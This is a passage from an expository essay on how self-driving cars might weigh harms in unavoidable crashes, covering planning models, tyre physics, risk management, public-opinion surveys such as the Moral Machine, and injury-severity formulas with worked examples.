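In the worked example, the car swerves left, toward the cyclist, because that option has the fewest expected deaths, at 0.7. If her risk of death is really 0.85, the expected deaths are 0.9 for driving straight on, 0.85 for swerving left and 0.8 for swerving right, so under the same rule the car would swerve right and hit the wall.

Several smaller errors can add up to one this large. Suppose the software got 0.7 by multiplying a 95% chance that the object is a cyclist, a 92% chance that she stays in the car's path and an 80% chance that the impact kills her. If the last two figures should have been 97% and 92%, the result should have been 0.85. Misjudging the impact speed alone can cause a larger error. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, whom Davnall quotes, found that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more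 than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

The passenger's risk is just as uncertain. Davnall also quotes D. C. Richards's figures for a driver's risk of death in a collision with a delta-v of 40 mph, which are 17% for a frontal impact and 85% for an impact on the driver's side. The 0.8 in the example is close to the side-impact figure. If the car were equally likely to hit the wall with its front or its driver's side, the risk would be about 0.5, leaving the passenger's age aside, and the wall would be the best option by a wide margin. So the right choice may depend on whether the car skids before reaching the wall.

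A defender of the formula can reply that a mistake does little harm when the two risks are nearly equal. If the cyclist's risk of death is really 0.7 and the car wrongly estimates it at 0.85, the car hits the wall and causes 0.8 expected deaths, 0.1 more than if it had hit the cyclist. Only a larger error would add more deaths than that. This is a good reply if only the total matters, but the error also exposes the passenger to an 80% risk of death that the rule, correctly applied, would have spared him.

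### Roff on planning without a moment of choice

Nyholm and Smids had already objected that trolley cases leave out uncertainty. In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Roff added that a self-driving car never faces a single decision like the bystander's at the switch. She expected cars to plan with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions without full knowledge of the situation.

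In a POMDP, the car keeps a belief $b(s)$, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state $s$ of the traffic around it. After taking action $a$ and receiving sensor reading $o$, it updates the belief:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of getting that reading in state $s'$. The planner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each belief, with the highest expected total reward:

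$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The reward $r$ scores each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less.

Whether a self-driving car ever has to choose between harming one person and harming another depends on dozens of small adjustments it makes beforehand, none of which looks like a moral dilemma. Suppose the car estimates a 10% chance that a woman at the kerb is about to cross. It then detects her glancing at the road, which 60% of people who are about to cross do, compared with 20% of those who are not. The chance that she will cross rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 25%, and the car slows down a little. It updates its estimate and adjusts its speed in this way many times a second.

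Roff also argued that training on dilemmas would not help, because a learning system needs many attempts and mistakes. She cited researchers who let a drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to navigate, which nobody can do with cars and pedestrians. Simulation avoids the injuries, but engineers still have to tell the system which outcomes were right, and people don't agree about that. Real dilemmas would also be unusual cases, where predictions based on past data are least reliable.

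Roff's argument assumes that cars plan with POMDPs and learn from rewards. She called POMDPs the most likely model but admitted that they need so much computation that engineers have to use approximations. Even if she was right about the software, people still make the moral choice when they design the car, because someone has to write the reward function and assign numbers to hitting a cyclist and hitting a wall. If engineers use one large penalty for any collision with people, they have decided that hitting three pedestrians is no worse than hitting one. Roff wanted the public to question engineers about the objectives they choose.

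Keeling makes a similar point in his defence of trolley cases. Sensors help estimate the probabilities of outcomes but not their values. He thinks cases whose outcomes are known for certain can help us work out the values, because they separate the question of what matters from the question of what will happen.

### Davnall on tyre grip

Davnall's main argument is about physics and applies however the car plans. A car can brake or steer only through the grip of its tyres, and that grip is limited. She compares it to a budget from which both braking and steering draw. If the car exceeds the budget, the tyres start to slide and grip even less. Braking force $a_b$ and sideways force $a_s$, both per unit of the car's mass, must satisfy roughly

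$$a_b^2 + a_s^2 \le a_{\max}^2$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with one person 10 metres ahead and another beside the lane at the same distance. This example assumes that $a_{\max}$ is 8 metres per second squared and ignores reaction time. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the first person at about 21 km/h. If it uses 80% of its grip for steering, which leaves 60% for braking, it moves sideways by about 2.3 metres and hits the second person at about 35 km/h.

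If the risk of death falls as steeply at low speeds as Rosén and Sander found it does between 50 and 30 km/h, the faster impact is about three times as likely to kill. Swerving would then save lives only if there were more than three people in the lane for each person beside it and the car had counted them correctly. This comparison also understates the risk of swerving, because the car may spin and hit people, or a wall, with its side. Davnall concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line.

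Davnall assumes working brakes, ordinary tyres and roads, and no other vehicles, so her argument doesn't cover the worked example. For physical reasons, a swerve leads to a faster and less predictable impact than braking in a straight line, but a slower collision with ten people can still be worse than a faster one with a hedge. Her argument therefore also depends on the car's sensors being too limited to identify such cases reliably enough. An apparently empty verge, for example, might hide a ditch that would roll the car over.

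Davnall's conclusion is weaker when other vehicles are involved. She claims only that an emergency stop is good enough to be worth considering. Braking hardly helps a car that is about to hit a heavy truck head-on. If a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a truck close behind, an emergency stop may cause a worse crash than driving into the tarpaulin.

Templeton reached a similar rule from the law. He expected manufacturers to keep cars where they have the right of way, even if that meant hitting several jaywalkers instead of one driver in the oncoming lane, because courts would punish leaving the lane and hurting someone. However, Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* that always braking is also a policy, and it needs defending if a car brakes and hits a child when it could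 have swerved into a wall.

### Helmets and false data

Better information would solve some of these problems but create others. In a harsher version of Goodall's two-motorcyclist case, the car has to hit one of them. If it minimises harm, it always hits the rider with the helmet, which penalises him for being careful. Robinson and colleagues similarly argue that if cars aim for whoever has the best protection, a buyer might be safer in a less sturdy car.

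How strong would this incentive be? Suppose a collision kills 40% of riders with helmets and 60% of riders without. In a share $d$ of the collisions that threaten a rider, a car is choosing between him and somebody with the opposite habit. A rider with a helmet is hit every time, so his risk is 0.4. A rider without one escapes whenever the car has a choice, so his risk is $0.6(1 - d)$. Leaving the helmet at home pays only if

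$$0.6(1 - d) < 0.4, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad d > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Dilemmas would have to make up more than a third of a rider's dangerous encounters with cars. This supports Leben's view that such a rule would hardly change behaviour. Goodall's complaint about fairness remains, since the careful rider is worse off in those few cases even if nobody stops wearing a helmet.

Goodall concludes that cars should perhaps ignore helmets, or that maximising safety is too simple a goal. But a car that ignored helmets and chose between the two riders at random would cause 0.5 expected deaths instead of 0.4.

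People might also falsify data in order to be spared, as Bendel worried. Davnall explains that the data would be easy to tamper with because a car can't see a person's health or criminal record and would have to rely on databases, identity cards or medical monitors. A crash leaves no time to consult these, so every car would have to collect the details from everyone nearby all the time. This would be a huge invasion of privacy, and richer pedestrians would probably find ways to send false signals.

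Passengers could cheat even more easily. When the car in the worked example minimised lost life-years, it sacrificed its 80-year-old passenger. If he registers as a 30-year-old with 50 years left to live, the car drives into the three pedestrians instead. Once enough people do this, the data become useless for estimating age, and honest passengers bear the risk. A rule like Gerdes and Thornton's, which only sorts obstacles by type, gives people much less to falsify.

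### How rare dilemmas are

Many critics think engineers can ignore these dilemmas because they almost never occur. Templeton asked how often his readers had faced such a choice, or heard of anyone who had. Goodall agrees that most drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one with time to reflect. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) calls the arguments about these dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use and says they should not inform engineering or policy. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi et al., 2021) instead proposes testing whether cars drive with common sense.

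Templeton and Goodall rely on experience here, not on a count of cases. Counting would be difficult because crash records show what a car hit but seldom what else it could have hit. Something that almost no driver experiences can still happen regularly in a large country. Roff puts the number of crashes in the United States at more than 5.5 million a year. If one in 10,000 were a dilemma, there would be more than 550 a year.

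Even so, the rarity of these dilemmas is a good reason not to delay self-driving cars until philosophers agree. Roff estimates that self-driving cars could prevent at least 12,000 deaths a year, or 1,000 a month, if everyone in the United States used them. If the best formula saved one more life than simple braking in each of the 550 dilemmas, a month's delay to perfect it would still lead to more deaths than the formula prevented in a year. Templeton called this a "meta-trolley problem", because people would die through inaction while others worked out whom to save.

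The rarity of real dilemmas also makes the formula more dangerous. Robohub's *slow down that runaway ethical trolley* notes that automatic emergency systems already on the market sometimes detect objects that don't exist. If a real dilemma occurred once in 100 million kilometres, and the software wrongly detected one every 10 million, ten out of 11 alarms would be false. Each false alarm could make the car swerve towards somebody for no reason. This is a stronger practical argument than rarity alone, because it gives engineers a reason to leave the formula out even if it would be right in a real dilemma.

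Keeling replies that a case can be relevant even if it never occurs. The ideal gas law describes real gases fairly well, even though no real gas is ideal. He uses an imaginary crash to test a claim by De Freitas and two colleagues that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. In it, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let him hit them, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to run him down. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter. His reply supports using such cases to test principles, but it doesn't show that a car needs a special rule for them.

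### The statistical trolley

The main reply to the practical objections is that cars distribute harm even when they never meet a dilemma. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no basis for choosing when every path is likely to cause casualties. They answer the objection that dilemmas are rare with the "statistical trolley". Each manoeuvre slightly changes the risks to passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, and over millions of journeys these changes lead to deaths.

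Suppose a fleet passes cyclists two billion times a year on roads with oncoming traffic. Engineers consider having the cars drive 20 centimetres closer to the cyclists, and therefore further from the oncoming cars:

| Lane position | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 cm closer to cyclists | 30 | 28 | 58 |

A cyclist's risk of death on each pass rises from one in 100 million to 1.5 in 100 million, which nobody on the road would notice. Yet the change kills ten more cyclists and saves 12 people in cars. An engineer will choose the second position if the aim is to minimise total deaths, or the original if protecting cyclists comes first.

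In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, the same three researchers imagine two car models. Crashes involving the first kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and crashes involving the second kill seven. The researchers ask whether many buyers would choose the second model and whether regulators should step in. Many regulators set a precedent when they banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because the bars disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

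With these ratios, anyone who looks only at total deaths can miss the trade-off. If each model is involved in 24 deaths, the first kills 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians, and the second kills 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians. With so few deaths, the difference might be due to chance. It might also reflect where people drive, since a model popular in cities will encounter more pedestrians regardless of its software. A regulator would have to compare the cars on similar roads and probably wait for more deaths, or else inspect the software.

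The statistical trolley is a convincing answer to the claim that these trade-offs don't arise. It also avoids much of the trouble with prediction, because engineers can estimate average risks from millions of passes and have months to check them, without needing to know whether a particular cyclist is ten years old. This supports using a formula to set lane positions and following distances, but it doesn't settle whether a car should steer towards one person to spare another in the last second before a crash.

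### Goodall's risk management

In the same 2016 paper, Goodall proposed treating all these decisions as risk management, the method engineers use for hazards such as nuclear reactors. Managers compare the expected harm of a meltdown with the cost of making the reactor safer. A car would weigh its possible actions the same way, as in Google's table of bad events.

Goodall saw several advantages in calculating expected harm. Investigators could trace a car's calculations after a crash, and engineers could correct the probabilities or magnitudes. The method also always recommends an action, whereas strict rules can conflict or lead to reckless behaviour. In his example, which uses Gerdes and Thornton's ranking, a car that must avoid hitting other vehicles might accelerate for a 1% chance of escape when braking would lead to a certain but minor collision. If the fast crash is ten times as harmful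 as the slow one, accelerating has an expected harm of 9.9, compared with 1 for braking.

Goodall also described the method's weaknesses. The government's value for preventing a statistical death is meant for small risks spread over many people, and he notes that most people don't use it when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggested that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. He gave no equation, but one suitable curve replaces each probability $p$ with

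$$f(p) = \frac{e^{kp} - 1}{e^k - 1}$$

where a larger $k$ makes the curve steeper. With $k = 3$, the costs in the worked example are about 0.23 for driving straight on, 0.38 for the cyclist and 0.53 for the wall, so the car drives into the three pedestrians. Maximin gives the same answer, but on this curve numbers still count, and the car would swerve into the cyclist if there were five pedestrians. With $k = 1$, it hits the cyclist even when there are only three, so someone would have to choose $k$ as well.

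Risk management can also discriminate by accident. Heavy vehicles do more damage in a collision, so a self-driving car might leave more space behind them than behind small ones. Over time, it would have more crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer. Goodall didn't think this made the practice wrong in itself, but he wanted developers to justify it ethically.

For that purpose, he borrowed seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it, whether they had a say in it, and whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure. In the lane position example, the cyclists gain nothing from the extra risk and have no say in it, while the manufacturer can sell a car that is safer for its passengers.

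## Taking the weights from public opinion

One question Goodall borrowed from Hansson is whether the people exposed to a risk had any say in it. An obvious way to give them a say is to ask them whom a car should spare and set the formula's weights from their answers. Since about 2015, researchers have collected such answers through online surveys, driving simulators and a web game with millions of players.

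### Approving of a car and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of US residents. *Science* published a version the following year. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, so they did not necessarily represent the population. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% of 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

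A programmer could turn these answers into a setting for the ethical knob. With a weight of $w$ on the passenger and $1 - w$ on everyone else, killing the passenger costs as much as killing $n$ pedestrians when

$$w = n(1 - w), \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{n}{n + 1}$$

Most participants rejected the trade for one pedestrian and accepted it for ten, so the majority's setting is between 0.5 and 0.91. Any setting in that range makes the car in the worked example hit the cyclist.

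People answered differently when they were asked what they would buy. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties, although participants still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy for themselves. A manufacturer that based its weight on purchase intentions would therefore protect passengers more than one that based it on moral judgements, even if both surveyed the same people.

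Gogoll and Müller proposed a law to solve their prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure. The participants disliked that solution too. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even for cars that could save ten people. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that the law might slow the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. They added that these attitudes might not last, because the public had only just started thinking about the issue.

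### A single value of life

People may act differently from how they answer a survey. For *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues therefore put 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, into a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from a wall of fog, one in each lane, and the participant used the arrow keys to choose which one to hit. The obstacles came from a set of 17 that included objects, animals, single people and groups. Participants could not brake, and they had four seconds to choose in half of the trials and one second in the other half.

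The researchers fitted a model that gives each obstacle a single number $v$, its "value of life". Leaving aside small corrections for the car's starting lane and for a general preference for left or right, the probability that a driver saves A and hits B is

$$P(\text{save A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

When drivers had four seconds to choose, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers would save the boy 65.5% of the time.

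The model predicted 91.6% of the choices in the four-second trials. A rival model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs predicted 89.3%, because it also fitted noise in the data. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that a one-dimensional scale describes these decisions well. But a third model, which gave one value to every individual person and another to every animal, did almost as well, at 91.2%. This suggests that most of the accuracy came from easy choices, such as a person against an object. The study therefore gives little support for any particular weight for a child or an adult. The researchers also left out three participants because more than half of their choices contradicted the model, which raises the reported accuracy slightly.

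The fitted values would not work as weights anyway, because only the differences between them affect the model's predictions. An engineer could add 10 to every value and predict the same choices, but a harm formula multiplies weights by probabilities, so adding 10 can change which option has the lower weighted harm. Suppose a car must hit either the boy, who would have a 70% chance of dying, or the man, who would have a 90% chance. With the original values, the weighted harm is 0.7 × 2.76 = 1.93 for the boy and 0.9 × 2.12 = 1.91 for the man, so the car hits the man. With 10 added to both values, the weighted harm is 8.9 for the boy and 10.9 for the man, so the car hits the boy. The engineer could fix the zero point by giving an empty lane a value of 0, but the values would still measure how consistently people chose, not how much worse they thought one death was than another.

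Time pressure made the choices less consistent. When drivers had one second to decide, the model's accuracy fell to 80.8% and the spread of the values shrank by half. When one lane was empty, drivers hit the only obstacle 12% of the time with one second to decide and 2.8% with four. Sütfeld and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer software to hurried humans. The result also weakens the case for copying human behaviour, since the clearest data come from drivers who had more time than a real crash allows.

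Simulators are more useful for studying some dilemmas than others. Sütfeld's team cite an experiment on the footbridge case in which about 10% of people endorsed pushing the man when they read about it, but up to 70% pushed him in virtual reality. For traffic dilemmas, *How does the method change what we measure?* describes two studies in which people made largely the same choices in virtual reality as they did in response to text. If that result holds, researchers can study traffic dilemmas with web surveys, which reach far more people.

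### The Moral Machine

The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each user saw a car with failed brakes that could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and clicked on the outcome they preferred.

Each session had 13 scenarios. Twelve tested six contrasts, with two scenarios for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, fit against large, higher status against lower, and women against men. The other was completely random. In every scenario, the software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

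Because the software assigned these features at random, the researchers could calculate the effect of each one by comparing how often users spared characters with and without it. For age, the effect is

$$\Delta = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}) = 0.49$$

averaged over the other features. Each younger group faced an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and users spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, which means that users chose it about 53% of the time.

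The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad's team grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. Users in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Users in richer countries with stronger institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. A manufacturer that copied these preferences would have to change a car's weights at some borders or apply one region's preferences in another.

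The players chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Nearly 40 million decisions make the random error tiny, but they do not correct for this self-selection. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as the "final word" on what societies prefer.

### Why an effect is not a weight

A weight measures how much worse one harm is than another, whereas an effect in the Moral Machine measures how often people chose one side. A larger effect can therefore accompany a smaller weight. Suppose everyone in one country thinks a child's death is 1% worse than an adult's. If nothing else differs, they all spare the child, and the effect of age is 1, the largest possible. In another country, three-quarters of the people think a child's death is ten times as bad as an adult's, and the rest think an adult's is slightly worse. The effect there is only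 0.5, although the average person cares far more about age.

A formula also has to set how much numbers count relative to age. In the worked example, the car has to compare three pedestrians of 40 with a child of ten. The Moral Machine's age scenarios always had equal numbers on both sides. Its scenarios about numbers put the same characters on both sides and added extra characters to one, so choosing the larger group never meant saving fewer children. Only the one random scenario in each session could set numbers against age.

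Researchers can use a survey to find this exchange rate. Sütfeld's team describe one by the economists Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, who asked people to choose between road safety measures that would save different numbers of people of different ages. They found that respondents cared more about how many years of life a measure saved than about how many lives. Such answers support minimising lost life-years rather than deaths.

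The size of an effect also depends on the choice of scenarios. The main analysis included no pairs in which both groups were of the same type, such as children against children. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such pairs equal representation would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, because users can't favour the young when everyone is young. The effect of age would drop from 0.49 to about 0.25 without anyone changing their mind. A programmer who used 0.49 as a weight would have to decide which set of scenarios was right.

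### Offering equal treatment as an answer

Players who thought that cars should ignore age could not give that answer. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have this option. They asked 2,352 people, in samples roughly representative of the United States and Britain, how to program a car. Some participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

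When respondents had to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equality when it was an option. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people, and equality was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Bigman and Gray added that if a forced choice between black and white people revealed a racial bias, nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

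In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the answers. The first two mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral version on 843 Americans, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their features. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. It remained high for gender, at 92.6%, and for social status, at 84.7%, but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

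Awad's team also had unpublished data from players who set a slider for each feature after their 13 decisions. The middle of the slider meant equality, which was the most common setting among 585,531 players for gender, fitness and status, but not for age, lawfulness, species or the number of lives. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have kept some players close to those choices.

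The two teams therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. With either method, people want cars to save more lives, and to ignore gender, fitness and status when they can say so directly. The teams disagree about age, and the survey answers depend too much on the format to settle that. If a programmer takes the equality answer literally and gives everyone a weight of 1, the car in the worked example hits the child, which some of the people who chose equality might not have expected.

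Both teams also left out an answer that many people might prefer, which is that the car should stay in its lane and make an emergency stop. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports on a survey in which participants wanted the car to do this by default, whether or not it led to the best outcome. The Moral Machine could not record that preference because the car in its scenarios could not brake.

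### Graded risks instead of certain deaths

Most of these surveys specified who would die. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, instead asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany about ordinary driving. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it left or right in 99 small steps. The chance of a collision was very small. It was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially as the car moved towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

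On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, although staying in the middle was the best way to avoid a collision. When the self-driving car was empty and one vehicle had a single passenger, each additional passenger in the other vehicle shifted the car about two steps. The shift was similar when participants imagined themselves in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was safest, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference could have been due to chance.

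This design can reveal a weight, at least in principle. Let $x$ be the distance from the fuller vehicle, as a share of the available space, and suppose that the risk of hitting it is proportional to $e^{-kx}$ and the risk of hitting the other vehicle to $e^{-k(1-x)}$. For somebody who thinks that hitting the fuller vehicle is $R$ times as bad, the best position is

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln R}{2k}$$

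Increasing the number of passengers from one to five shifted the empty car by about nine steps, or 0.09 of the space. If $k$ is 5, this implies that people treated hitting the fuller vehicle as about 2.4 times as bad. If $k$ is 10, the figure is nearly six times, more than the five lives alone would justify. Both values of $k$ are invented, but they show that the same answers can imply very different weights, depending on how steeply the risk rises and how well participants understood this.

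Krügel and Uhl suggest that Bonnefon's social dilemma may be milder when people face small risks instead of certain death. This is plausible, since someone might enter a burning building to save a child but refuse if death were certain. But the two studies also asked different questions. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, but not which car people would buy. Bonnefon's participants approved of the sacrifice even when they imagined themselves in the car, and became reluctant when asked what they would buy.

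In a 2022 preprint, Krügel and Uhl reported that 4,104 people began the survey, but only the 1,807 who correctly answered two control questions could complete it. More than half therefore had no influence on the result. Excluding them is reasonable in an experiment about a technical trade-off, but harder to defend if the survey is meant to give the public a say.

### Whether opinion can justify a weight

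Even a perfect survey would only establish what people prefer. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the British philosopher John Harris objected that public agreement does not give anyone moral permission to program cars to kill according to those preferences. Bigman and Gray's example of race supports him. Most people would reject a racist weight however many respondents favoured it, so they must be judging it by some other standard. If that standard can overrule a popular weight, popularity alone can't justify the weights that meet it.

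In the original paper, Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They argued that people will not buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the rules unacceptable. Public acceptance therefore affects whether a policy will work, which is a good reason for a government to know what the public thinks, but it does not make the policy right.

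Krügel and Uhl go further in their preprint. Following Hansson's idea that a risk can be acceptable if there is consensus about it, they suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build an "aggregate consensus". But an average is not a consensus. If half the participants leave the car in the middle and the other half move it 20 steps, the average is ten steps, which nobody chose. A majority can also vote to shift risk onto other people. In the imaginary town with 100,000 cyclists, the other 900,000 residents would gain from a rule that made cars swerve into cyclists, and a representative survey would probably favour it. Hansson asks whether the people who bear a risk have a say in it, and here the cyclists would be outvoted.

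Opinion is more useful where moral principles rule out some weights but don't determine the rest. Von Ungern-Sternberg's legislature has to decide whether severe brain damage counts for more or less than a fifth of a death, and that weight can't be derived from any principle of equality. Asking people how they would trade their own risk of severe brain damage against their own risk of death would give the legislature at least some evidence.

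Governments can also use surveys to anticipate how the public will react to a rule adopted for other reasons. Germany's ethics commission rejected distinctions based on age, while the Moral Machine's players strongly favoured sparing children. Awad and colleagues concluded that policymakers who give children no special status must be able to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

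## Harm as injury and harm as risk, 2019 to 2026

Players of the Moral Machine chose who should die, but most people hurt in traffic survive. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) cites World Health Organization estimates of 1.35 million road deaths and up to 50 million injuries a year. From about 2019, engineers published formulas that predict how badly a crash would injure each person. Some then had the car manage everyone's risk throughout the journey instead of treating crashes as a special case.

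### Predicting injury from delta-v

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) reproduces results from a British study of 108 collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. At impact speeds of 40 to 50 km/h, 13% of the pedestrians died and 65% were severely injured, so a count of deaths would leave out five severe injuries for every death. The percentages are rough because the study covered so few collisions. At 50 to 60 km/h, the share who died was slightly lower, at 11%.

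Engineers predict such injuries mainly from delta-v, the change in velocity. If two cars with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ crash and stay locked together, conservation of momentum gives their common velocity afterwards:

$$v_f = \frac{m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) uses masses of 2,185 kg and 1,145 kg for cars in its simulations. If two cars with these masses collide head-on, each travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the wreck moves at 3.1 m/s in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car's velocity changes by 6.9 m/s (its delta-v) and the lighter car's by 13.1 m/s, so the people in the lighter car are in much more danger.

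Crash researchers use accident records to link delta-v to injuries, which they grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale from 0 to 6. MAIS3+ means that a person's worst injury is at level 3, "serious", or higher. Evans and colleagues treat a collision as severe once the chance of such an injury reaches about 10%, and take these thresholds from earlier research:

| Collision | Delta-v at which it counts as severe |
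|---|---|
| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) |
| Vehicle, frontal | 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) |
| Vehicle, from behind | 10.56 m/s (38 km/h) |
| Vehicle, driver's side | 5.56 m/s (20 km/h) |
| Vehicle, passenger's side | 6.39 m/s (23 km/h) |

By this standard, the head-on crash is severe for the people in the lighter car but not for those in the heavier one.

The vehicle thresholds come from American data on front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 who wore seat belts. They don't cover the 80-year-old passenger in the worked example or a child in the back seat. The pedestrian threshold uses a different index, which adds the squares of the levels of the three worst injuries. An injury counts as severe only if the total is above 9, so a single level-3 injury, which scores 9, is not severe for a pedestrian, although it is for a passenger.

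### The Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues used these measurements in a rule for dilemma situations that they call the Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. A road user's valence represents how acceptable society finds it to satisfy that claim. The rule works in four steps:

1. For each possible collision, the software calculates the harm to each road user, $h = c \times \Delta v$. The vulnerability constant is $c = 1/(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury.
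2. It multiplies each harm by its probability and adds the results to get expected harm. A manoeuvre usually succeeds with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise turns into one of the manoeuvres on either side of it, with a probability of 0.1 each.
3. It ranks the road users by valence.
4. It applies a "moral profile", a rule that settles conflicts between the passengers and everyone else.

Their example ranking draws on the Moral Machine. Pedestrians aged 18 or under come first, followed by pedestrians aged 65 or over, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. A vehicle's rank depends on how many highly ranked people are in it.

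They describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the highest-ranked road user unless the risk to its own passengers is severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to a higher-ranked road user is severe.

In their simulated case, a self-driving car carrying a child and two adults can swerve left into a small car, continue straight into a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the small car second because it carries a child and an old person, and the self-driving car last.

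At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the passengers' harm is 8.77 if they hit the small car and 15.80 if they hit the wall. The model assumes that hitting a pedestrian doesn't slow the car, so their harm in that collision is zero. If the car aims for the pedestrian, its passengers' expected harm is

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 8.77 + 0.1 \times 15.80 = 2.46$$

The table gives the expected harms at that speed and at half of it.

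| Speed | Manoeuvre | Own passengers | Pedestrian | People in the small car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Left, into the small car | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 |
| 54 km/h | Straight on, into the pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 |
| 54 km/h | Right, into the wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 27 km/h | Left, into the small car | 4.08 | 0.56 | 9.76 |
| 27 km/h | Straight on, into the pedestrian | 1.12 | 4.51 | 1.08 |
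| 27 km/h | Right, into the wall | 4.86 | 0.56 | 0 |

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. For the swerves, the success rate is 0.8 for the car's own passengers but 0.9 for the people in the small car. Using 0.9 for both would not change any of the choices.

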